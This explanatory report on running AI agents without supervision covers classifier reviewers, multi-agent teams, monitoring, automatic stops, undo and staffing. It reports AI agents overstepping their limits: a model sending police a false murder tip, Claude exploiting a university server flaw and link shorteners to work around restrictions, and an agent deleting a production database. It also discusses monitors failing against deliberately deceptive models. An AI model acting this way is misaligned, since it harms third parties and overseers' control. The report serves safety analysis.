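Fixed limits and model reviewers therefore catch different mistakes. A sandbox can fail because someone configured it too loosely, while a classifier can fail because it misreads a request, so their failures should be less correlated than those of two similar models. But neither helps much with the cancelled order, because the agent needs access to the shipping system to do its job, so the sandbox has to allow the shipment.

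### Whether more AI reviewers add independence

A person can be a useful reviewer partly because people make different mistakes than AI models do. A second AI model may make the same mistakes as the first, especially if both come from the same developer. Auto mode's classifier and the agent it reviews are both Claude models. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier removes one source of shared error, but similar training may still give the two models similar blind spots.

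Dividing work among several AI agents can also leave nobody checking the work as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and an untreated sepsis patient would die.

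The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to decide which goal to sacrifice. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even with perfect selection, the average cost would be $1,445.

Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was largest for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, at about 59 percentage points. It was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. So a more capable model doesn't necessarily make a safer team,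 and results on one task don't predict results on another.

To find out why teams of agents caught fewer sepsis cases than single agents, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Across all five models, the difference in cases caught was 24 percentage points, and it fell to 4 after adjusting for these three behaviours.

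That suggests a diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent handles its own part and leaves the overall result to others. The evidence doesn't prove this, because the researchers observed these behaviours instead of assigning them at random, and the link was weaker in the news task.

Adding reviewers did not consistently bring teams back to the level of single agents, whether each programmer had a reviewer, programmers reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everyone. Telling reviewers to look specifically for safety problems in the system as a whole did not consistently do so either.

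Teams did best when one agent was in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements at the start. In the sepsis task, teams with both caught a share of cases 32 points higher than ordinary teams did. The safety agent alone added 26 points, and the written requirements alone added 15.

These teams built software rather than approving individual actions, and all of them ran on Claude models, so the results apply only indirectly to auto mode and Auto-review. Still, a reviewer that judges one command at a time is in a similar position to a programmer responsible for one module. It may approve many reasonable steps without anyone checking whether the result works. A person affected by the result has a reason to check, but the experiment suggests that a machine reviewer needs to be explicitly given that responsibility.

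Claude Code reviews more than single commands when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent takes orders from the first, not the user, but those orders would look to a reviewer like the user's genuine consent. The classifier therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over, each action as the second agent works, and the whole record at the end. If the last check finds a problem, the first agent still receives the second agent's report, with a warning attached.

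UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening. Trębacz and colleagues already warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

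## Stopping, undoing and calling for help without a supervisor

Every reviewer lets some harmful actions through. Someone or something then has to notice the action, stop the system, repair the damage and, if the software can't fix the problem, reach a person who can. A supervisor at the screen may do all of this within minutes. Without a supervisor, each of these tasks needs its own mechanism.

### Noticing

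On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. In an automated test, the model had to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

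The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators, so a filter on someone else's website limited the harm. Nothing had visibly gone wrong on Anthropic's side. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms, and a successful submission produces no error message.

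The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, new tools blocked all the cases in Anthropic's report, but this is weak evidence that they would block cases nobody has found yet.

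Searching old records can be slow and incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident there, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

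Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Even a check that raised a false alarm only once in a million transcripts would have produced about 480 false alarms alongside the four real ones. A first pass that uses little compute makes a search on this scale practical, but transcripts it filters out never reach the second stage.

Late detection usually does more harm than slow stopping. If an agent issues one wrong refund a minute and nobody notices for eight hours, it has already issued 480. Stopping the agent in one second instead of ten minutes would prevent only 10 further wrong refunds.

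The alternative is to detect trouble as it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This covers detecting, stopping and calling for help, but only for the kinds of event its developers had in mind.

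### Stopping

Staff at the trading firm Knight Capital saw within minutes that something was wrong on 1 August 2012, and the firm still lost more than $460 million. The SEC's 2013 order against Knight describes what happened:

1. Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
2. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, customers' orders switched the old function on again at the eighth server.
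3. The old function broke each customer order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had filled the order. Knight had moved the part that kept count in 2005, so now it just kept sending orders.
4. Looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. That switched on the old function there too.

In 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them.

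Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders. At that morning's average pace of about $2.5 million a second, an automatic stop at that limit would have acted within about a second. The exchange's halt during the flash crash was also an automatic stop.

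Run-time assurance is a general method for building automatic stops. An influential version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In this design, a complex controller runs the system but is too complicated to verify. A simple controller performs worse, but engineers can prove that it keeps the system safe as long as it takes over in time. A monitor checks the system's state and hands control to the simple controller before it is too late.

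Take a delivery robot that moves at a constant speed v. An AI model steers it, and the simple controller does nothing but brake. If the brakes slow the robot at a rate a, it needs v²/(2a) to stop. If the monitor checks every τ seconds, the robot may travel another vτ before the next check. The model may therefore keep control only while the distance d to the nearest obstacle satisfies

d > vτ + v²/(2a)

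If the robot moves at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and is checked ten times a second, the monitor has to take over at 1.2 metres. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand how the model steers, but it does depend on the braking figure, and the floor can change after someone has written that figure down. On a wet floor where the brakes work half as well, the robot needs 2.2 metres, and a monitor that still waits until 1.2 will act too late.

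The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have had a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Here the pilot plays the role of the complex controller that nobody can verify. Researchers have also applied run-time assurance to machine learning, as in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020).

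The same reasoning works for an AI agent when the danger is something software can count. Suppose an agent may refund at most $5,000 an hour and no single refund can exceed $200. A monitor that halts refunds once the total passes $4,800 guarantees that the agent stays within the limit, whatever the model does. No such number measures how close an agent is to misleading the police, so developers have to use classifiers for harms like that, and classifiers can be wrong.

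### Where it is safe to stop

A monitor also needs a safe state to put the system in, which is a condition the system can hold without further decisions. This is easy for most batch jobs. An agent renaming 10,000 files, for example, can stop after any of them and leave the rest until morning. But developers still have to choose the stopping points, because halting a bank transfer after the money has left one account and before it reaches the other would be worse than letting it finish.

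When a trading firm stops sending orders, its positions stop growing, but it still owns shares whose prices can fall. A car can stop almost anywhere, though a parking space is much safer than the middle of a junction. An aircraft can't stop until it has landed, so its fallback has to find a runway, fly there and land. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first certified in 2020, does this for some small aircraft when the pilot can't. It needs navigation, weather data and control of the engine and brakes, and is itself a complicated system that engineers have to verify.

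### Agents that keep going

Stopping also depends on how the model behaves when it meets an obstacle. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Bot Mutiny describes one case, in which Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's scientific tool. A person with the same task would probably have emailed the university. Claude instead found a script on the university's server that would send back any file on request. It used the script to get a copy of the script's own code, found a flaw in it and exploited the flaw to run commands on the server.

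In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above finishing the task, and requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well models would follow it.

Anthropic is also changing its training, but acknowledges that training alone isn't enough, at least in the short term. A stop outside the model, such as a spending cap or a revoked password, doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

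### Undoing

Some mistakes happen too fast for any person to stop. On 24 April 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was supposed to be working on staging, a separate copy for testing. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that one request to the hosting company, Railway, removed the database and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

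Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token stored on the user's machine. The token, which works like a password for software, gave access to everything in the account. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion through the interface for programs took effect at once. The agent's request also deleted the customer's backups, or at least made them look unavailable. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab writes that the company recovered all the data.

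Three safeguards would have changed the outcome in different ways:

| Safeguard | What would have happened | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A token that works only for staging | Railway refuses the request and the database stays up | Somebody has to choose the narrow token when creating it |
| Deletion delayed by 48 hours | The customer cancels the deletion | Somebody has to notice within 48 hours |
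| Backups the token can't delete | The database goes down and the company restores a copy | Data since the last backup is lost |

The narrow token is the best of these because it prevents the damage. Railway offered one, but Abdelwahab concedes that customers could easily end up with a broader token than they needed. The backups at the other site were an independent layer, but one mistake could remove both the database and the backups that shared its token. A company that backs up once a day loses about 12 hours of data on average when it restores a copy.

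Railway already knew about the missing delay. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, a customer asks for help after losing a database on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applies only to deletions made on the website. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the window to API deletions.

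An undo window has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the mistake. Forty-eight hours is plenty for a missing database, because customers complain as soon as the software stops working. It would be too short for a mistake like the false police tip, which Anthropic found after 72 days. It would probably also be too short for the accidental deletion of a few old records, since nobody may look for them until the end of the year.

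Researchers are building undo into the tools agents use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which analysed the 290 reports about agents and users' files, also presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots that the agent can return to. The agent corrected its own mistakes in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less.

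Undo can also make agents more effective by letting them try something and take it back. *STRATUS* (2025) describes a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud services and reverses any repair that makes things worse. On two sets of test problems, the team fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents, though it differed from them in other ways too. The delay from supporting undo seems manageable. A prototype in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) takes a snapshot of the file system and restores it if a step fails, which adds about 1.8 seconds to each step, or half an hour over 1,000 steps.

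These systems can reverse only changes to data they control. Restoring a snapshot doesn't unsend an email, and changing a leaked password doesn't remove the copies somebody has already made of files they accessed with it. A bank can ask for a mistaken payment back, but the recipient may have spent it. A firm that bought the wrong shares can sell them only at the new price. At the 0.8% rate of irreversible actions in Anthropic's usage data, an agent making 1,000 tool calls a night would take about eight.

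Developers can sometimes make such an action reversible for a while by delaying it. An email that waits in an outbox for ten minutes is easy to cancel if something checks the outbox during that time.

### When the software gives up

When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, Claude is instructed to look for a safer way to do the task and not to get around the block. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and escalates to the user. If the agent is running without an interface, nobody can answer, so the program shuts down instead.

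The rule allows for some mistaken blocks. With 0.4% of harmless actions blocked, an agent taking 1,000 harmless actions overnight would have about four blocked. It would reach 20 after about 5,000 harmless actions, so mistaken blocks alone would end only a very long run.

It can also let dangerous actions through. If each dangerous action has an 83% chance of being caught and the agent tries three different ones in a row, the chance that all three are caught is 0.83³, or 57%. In the other 43% of cases, at least one gets through before the rule stops the agent. The real figure could be lower, because a classifier that has blocked an action will probably block a close variant too. But an agent that is good at finding alternatives is also good at finding actions the classifier misses.

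### How many people it takes to answer

Someone also has to be free when the system calls. Suppose a company runs 1,000 systems that each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes a person three minutes. The number of people busy at any moment is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the length of each request in hours. Now suppose that something affects all the systems at once, so that each asks six times an hour:

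| | Ordinary hour | Shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per system | 0.5 | 6 |
| Requests in total | 500 | 6,000 |
| People busy | 25 | 300 |
| Systems per person | 40 | 3.3 |

A company with exactly 25 people would fall behind, because requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and vary in length as queueing models usually assume, 30 people are enough to keep the average wait to about 9 seconds.

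Those 30 people can answer 600 requests an hour. During the shared event, each running system asks for help six times an hour, so they can keep only about 100 systems running. The other 900 would be waiting or getting help, and a typical wait would be nearly an hour and a half. Staffing that works very well on an ordinary day can therefore leave almost the whole fleet stopped during a shared event.

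### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and had the cars pull over and park.

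Stopping was safe for each car and its passengers, but not for the city around them. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters responding to two fires. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo counted 829 vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. in a filing to California's regulator, so SFCTA's figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars.

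Waymo's staffing is close to the example above. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly 43 vehicles per worker. But Waymo wrote in a letter to the US Senate, quoted by The Verge, that its requests "typically last only seconds", much less than the three minutes in the example.

If that had held during the power cut, the backlog should have been brief. Even if all 829 cars had requested help at once, 70 people taking 15 seconds per answer would have cleared the queue in about three minutes. At three minutes per answer, they would have needed about 36 minutes. So either the requests took much longer than usual, cars sent requests repeatedly, fewer people were available, or the messages weren't getting through.

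All of these are plausible. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. The same event could therefore have increased the demand for help and disconnected the cars from the people who could provide it. A stalled car may also be harder to help than a moving one. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in the right order, which is difficult if each worker deals with one car at a time.

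Waymo has not released the figures that would settle the matter. At a hearing in March 2026, it declined to tell city supervisors the ratio of remote workers to cars or how long the cars had blocked traffic. It had earlier cited trade secrets when officials asked how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

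Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. It introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they worked during smaller power cuts. Cars now receive information about regional outages so they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with less delay. This is a sensible choice, because hiring enough people for the worst hour would be very expensive, but it means the cars make more of these decisions alone during an emergency.

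Help from a person can also be wrong. Senator Markey's office investigated seven operators of driverless vehicles in 2026, and every company claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote workers. The office said a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

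## Whether autonomy raises or lowers design effort

After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo changed its software so that its cars would ask for help less often. This leaves less work for the people who answer requests and more for the engineers, who have to make sure in advance that a car can safely cross a junction by itself when the traffic lights are out.

The general claim is that autonomy moves work from operation to design, because engineers have to foresee, specify, build and verify a replacement for everything the person would have noticed. Suppose a clerk checks the invoices an AI agent is about to pay and rejects a duplicate. To replace the clerk, engineers have to foresee that duplicates will occur and specify what counts as one, which is hard because two bills for the same amount may be a mistake or two months' rent. They then have to build the check and verify that it catches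 duplicates without blocking legitimate payments.

The claim applies only if the system must stay as safe as it was with the person. A company that accepts more duplicate payments can remove the clerk without building a replacement. The claim also covers only design effort. A check that takes 200 hours to build and saves 40 hours of the clerk's time a year raises design effort but lowers total effort after five years.

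A direct test would compare the hours spent designing the same system with and without a person in the loop. The best-known arguments rest on experience and reasoning instead.

### What automation leaves behind

The classic argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper on process plants and aircraft. Designers who try to eliminate operators because they think them unreliable also make mistakes, which can become a major source of trouble once the plant is running. They also leave the operator a possibly arbitrary collection of tasks that they can't think how to automate. Bainbridge has no figures for designers' mistakes because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish.

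If nobody is there to inherit the leftover tasks, designers have to automate those as well. How hard that is depends on how the system fails:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can do it automatically.
- If the process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is wrong and shut it down by hand.
- If it can fail within seconds, as a pressurised-water reactor can, it needs a reliable automatic response "whatever the investment needed". If engineers can't provide one and the cost of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge thinks nobody should build the plant.

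Full autonomy rules out manual shutdown, so even a slow failure that an operator could have handled needs an automatic response. Engineers can allow more time for that response than they could in a reactor.

Bradshaw and colleagues doubt that autonomy removes the work of operating a system. One of the seven myths they list is that a machine can simply take a person's place in a task. A household robot may do many things by itself, but its owner has to set its goals and monitor its progress. They also cite the "law of stretched systems", according to which people use any improvement to do more, or to do it faster, so the workload doesn't fall as expected. *The autonomy paradox* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the same result with military drones, which had no crew aboard but still needed several shifts of operators, maintainers and intelligence analysts on the ground. If that is typical,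 autonomy can add design work without removing much operating work.

The report that prompted their article, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), is more hopeful about staffing. Its task force found that the Pentagon was underusing proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing. Among other things, it blamed poor design and the rush to send systems into combat without enough time for training. It wanted new test methods for problems specific to autonomy. It also wanted autonomy software that engineers could upgrade without building a new vehicle, which it considered key to reducing staff. In other words, it expected more work on design and testing to reduce the work of operating the systems. This supports the claim, but it is expert judgement, not measurement. The task force also thought the main value of unmanned systems was to extend what people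 can do, not to replace them.

### What an operator is worth in a chemical plant

Safety engineers quantify an operator's contribution. In layer-of-protection analysis, a method for chemical plants and similar sites, they estimate how often a fault will occur and multiply that by the chance that each safeguard, or layer, fails to stop it. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a draft annex to the international safety standard IEC 61511. The annex gives typical failure probabilities of 1 in 100 for a relief valve and 1 in 10 for an operator responding to an alarm.

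Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the same tenfold convention. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company can claim that an ordinary alarm with an operator's response reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. To claim more, the company has to meet the stricter requirements of IEC 61511.

Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 years, a protective device fails 1 time in 100 and the operator fails 1 time in 10:

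| | With the operator | Without the operator | With a new layer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the device fails | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the operator fails | 0.1 | – | – |
| Chance that the new layer fails | – | – | 0.1 |
| Accidents per year | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| One accident in | 10,000 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |

Without the operator, accidents are ten times as frequent. To restore the original level of safety, engineers have to build another layer that fails no more than 1 time in 10, and prove that it meets that limit.

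How good does the new equipment have to be? Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives the usual approximation for a device that can break without anyone noticing:

PFD = λT/2

Here PFD is the average probability that the device fails when needed, λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by 2 because a device breaks, on average, halfway between two tests, so the fault stays hidden for half the interval. With one test a year, a PFD of 0.1 allows a hidden failure every five years, which isn't a demanding standard.

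In the draft annex's own example, when a reactor loses its cooling water, an operator hears an alarm and shuts off the steam that heats the reactor. The engineers decide to add a switch, a relay and a valve that shut off the steam automatically. This costs little because the reactor already has a pressure sensor, and the design target is 1 failure in 100, a tenth of the operator's failure rate.

So an operator's response to an alarm can be easy to replace. But the calculation includes only one alarm and one action, because a layer is credited for preventing one specific hazard. It leaves out an operator smelling a leak or remembering that a contractor worked on a valve the day before, although such unprompted noticing is much harder to replace.

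### When the operator earns no credit

Many operators don't qualify for the tenfold credit. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, guidance from a UK industry and government group, sets conditions for claiming it. Someone must always be available, have practised the response and have time to observe the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan what to do and act before it is too late. For a simple analysis, the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment they use must also be separate from every other layer. Chambers writes that HSE would reject a claim if, for example, the operator depended on the same sensor as the plant's control system.

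The guidance on fuel storage is just as strict about one person checking another's work. People may take less care if they know somebody will check what they do. Under the guidance, a company should claim no risk reduction from a check unless it can explain in writing how the checker would succeed where the first person failed. For people under stress, the draft annex gives a failure probability of 0.5 to 1. Practitioners disagree about less clear cases. According to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, some give an operator's response no credit, while others credit it with more than a tenfold reduction in risk.

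People who approve an AI agent's actions would often fail to meet these conditions. Suppose the operator in the example missed 86.4% of dangers, as Anthropic's testers did. The plant would have an accident about once in 1,160 years with the operator and once in 1,000 years without. A layer that works only 14% of the time could replace that operator.

The amount of design work therefore depends on how good the person was at the job. Designers have much more to replace when they remove a skilled operator with a practised response than when they remove someone who clicks "approve" by reflex, though in the second case the system may not have been safe enough to begin with.

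### Cars without drivers

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of car electronics, ties design requirements to what a driver can do. Engineers rate each hazard for the severity of the possible injuries, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous), and controllability. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that controllability means control by the driver, not by the car's electronics.

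The three ratings together determine the required integrity level, which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. QM means that ordinary quality management is enough. These rows come from the full grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*:

| Worst injury | Exposure | Easy to control (C1) | Usually controllable (C2) | Hard or impossible to control (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
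| Life-threatening or fatal | High | B | C | D |
| Life-threatening or fatal | Low | QM | A | B |
| Light or moderate | High | QM | A | B |
| Light or moderate | Low | QM | QM | QM |

According to EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work?*, controllability is always C3 when there is no active driver. A fault that could kill someone in everyday traffic goes from level B to level D if a driver who could easily have handled it is removed. Of the 12 combinations of severity and exposure, 3 need an integrity level above QM when an attentive driver can easily control the car, and 9 do when there is no driver.

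The requirements increase even more for some hazards. If drivers in general can control a hazard, ISO 26262 rates it C0 and places no requirements on it. The same hazard in a driverless car can require level D.

An integrity level sets how rigorous the engineering must be, not how many hours it takes, so the grid can't be used to show that a driverless car needs twice the work. The grid also suits driverless cars poorly. A backup computer that could bring the car safely to a halt doesn't improve the controllability rating, because it isn't a driver. EE World reports that engineers are reconsidering the definition of controllability because of automated vehicles, and Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid propose extending it to tasks that people and automation share.

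ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but the designers of a driverless car also have to replace the driver's ability to see and understand the road when everything is working. Limiting where the car goes makes this more manageable because engineers have fewer situations to foresee. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) notes that US vehicles with little or no driver responsibility generally operate only in specific services in select cities, though regulation and cost are probably also part of the reason.

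### Proving that failures are rare

It is often easier to build a safeguard than to prove that it works. If a safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, we need enough tests that a safeguard that bad would pass them all less than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small p, this works out at about 3/p tests:

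| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Each tenfold improvement in reliability takes ten times as many tests to prove. A single failure during testing raises the number needed by more than half.

Even a good test record is limited evidence of reliability. In the draft annex's example, the reactor's relief valve has been tested every year for 15 years with no sign of a blockage. That record alone shows only that the valve's PFD is no higher than about 0.1. To support their figure of 0.01, the engineers have to draw on experience with many similar valves.

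Independent safety layers make a system's reliability easier to prove. Testing two devices separately, for failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, takes about 330 tests, while directly proving a combined rate of 1 in 1,000 takes almost 3,000. But someone has to show that the layers are independent, which is also design work. Before the 2005 explosion at Britain's Buncefield fuel depot, as Chambers describes, operators of such sites relied on people both to fill the tanks and to guard against filling mistakes. After the explosion, they added an electromechanical safeguard against overfilling.

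Realistic test cases for AI agents are scarce. Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions for testing auto mode, because Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to record and label it. Even a perfect score on 52 cases would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 5.6%. Showing that it was below 1% would take a perfect score on 299. If 2 in 1,000 actions are dangerous, Anthropic would have to search through about 150,000 real actions to find that many cases.

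Synthetic cases are quicker to produce, but a safeguard that catches invented attacks may still miss real mistakes. Test results can also go out of date. Relief valves of the same design behave much the same for decades, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and a test of the old model is only indirect evidence about the new one.

### Right once and right every time

Current models can do many tasks, but an agent working alone also has to do them reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the difference between being able to do a task and doing it every time. It used 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants.

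The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They also got the answer right at least once in every group. But their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped much less than it did on text.

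The test exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models got wrong. It also covers single questions rather than long tasks with tools, where small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time has a 54% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake, if its errors are independent.

If a person checks an agent's work, some mistakes do no harm beyond the time spent fixing them. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 30 wrong. A reviewer who catches half of those mistakes leaves 15. For the agent to do as well alone, its designers would have to halve its error rate, from 3% to 1.5%.

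Having an agent answer three times and go with the majority raises 97% accuracy to about 99.7%, provided the errors are independent. But a model that can't see the steam on a mug may miscount the mug all three times. Designers then have to discover that they need a different kind of check before they can add one.

### Where autonomy saves effort

Capable models remove some of the work of specification. Engineers once had to write a rule for each exception, but a model can often replan when something unexpected happens. Models can also make safeguards easier to specify. Anthropic instructs auto mode's classifier to judge what an action would do rather than how the command looks. If an agent writes harmful code to a file and then runs the file, the classifier should judge the code. A fixed list of forbidden commands would need a separate entry for each such trick and would never be complete.

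A general instruction is quick to write, but it makes verification harder. Engineers can read a list of rules and see what it covers, but with a model they have to test a sample of cases and infer how it will handle the rest. Capable models therefore shift design effort from writing rules to testing. Total effort probably falls when occasional mistakes are acceptable and rises when someone has to prove that mistakes are very rare.

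A safeguard takes less work per company when many companies share it. If 200 hours of work on a safeguard serve 10,000 companies, that is 72 seconds per company. Auto mode comes with default rules, so a company can start using it without writing any. One customer, Garner Health, turned it on for all 550 employees and no longer depends on manually maintained lists of permitted commands. Reducing supervision probably reduced that company's design work too.

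A shared safeguard can't include what only one company knows, such as which customer still depends on an old file. Each company has to add those facts itself or go without them. A flaw in a shared safeguard also affects everyone who uses it, so its developer has reason to test it more thoroughly than any one company would.

Keeping a person in the loop also takes design effort if the person is to be useful. Bainbridge points out that people who rarely intervene need regular practice, perhaps on a realistic simulator, and alarms that don't confuse them. The computer may also have to work more slowly or less efficiently so that they can follow its decisions. Ironically, she adds, the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

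Designers also have to allow time for people to respond. In a worked example in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, fuel flows into a tank at 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The site allows five minutes for the response to a high-level alarm, so it has to leave room in the tank for 100 cubic metres. An automatic cut-off that takes two minutes needs room for only 40.

### More code with auto mode

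Anthropic reports that among companies on its Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, auto mode users "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). This doesn't establish that autonomy saves effort overall. Anthropic doesn't say whether "ship" means that developers submitted the changes or that their teams accepted them, and it doesn't explain the comparison. People who chose auto mode may have been more productive already.

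Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, the increase measures what developers produce with a finished safeguard. It doesn't measure the work of designing one, which Anthropic did when it built and tested auto mode. If anything, this fits the claim, since one company did more design work and many users then had less to do.

The figure doesn't measure how much work is left for people, either. Engineers at Adobe and Nuro still review the finished pull requests. If they receive 25% more of them and review each as carefully as before, they spend 25% more time on review.

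### Which systems need more design

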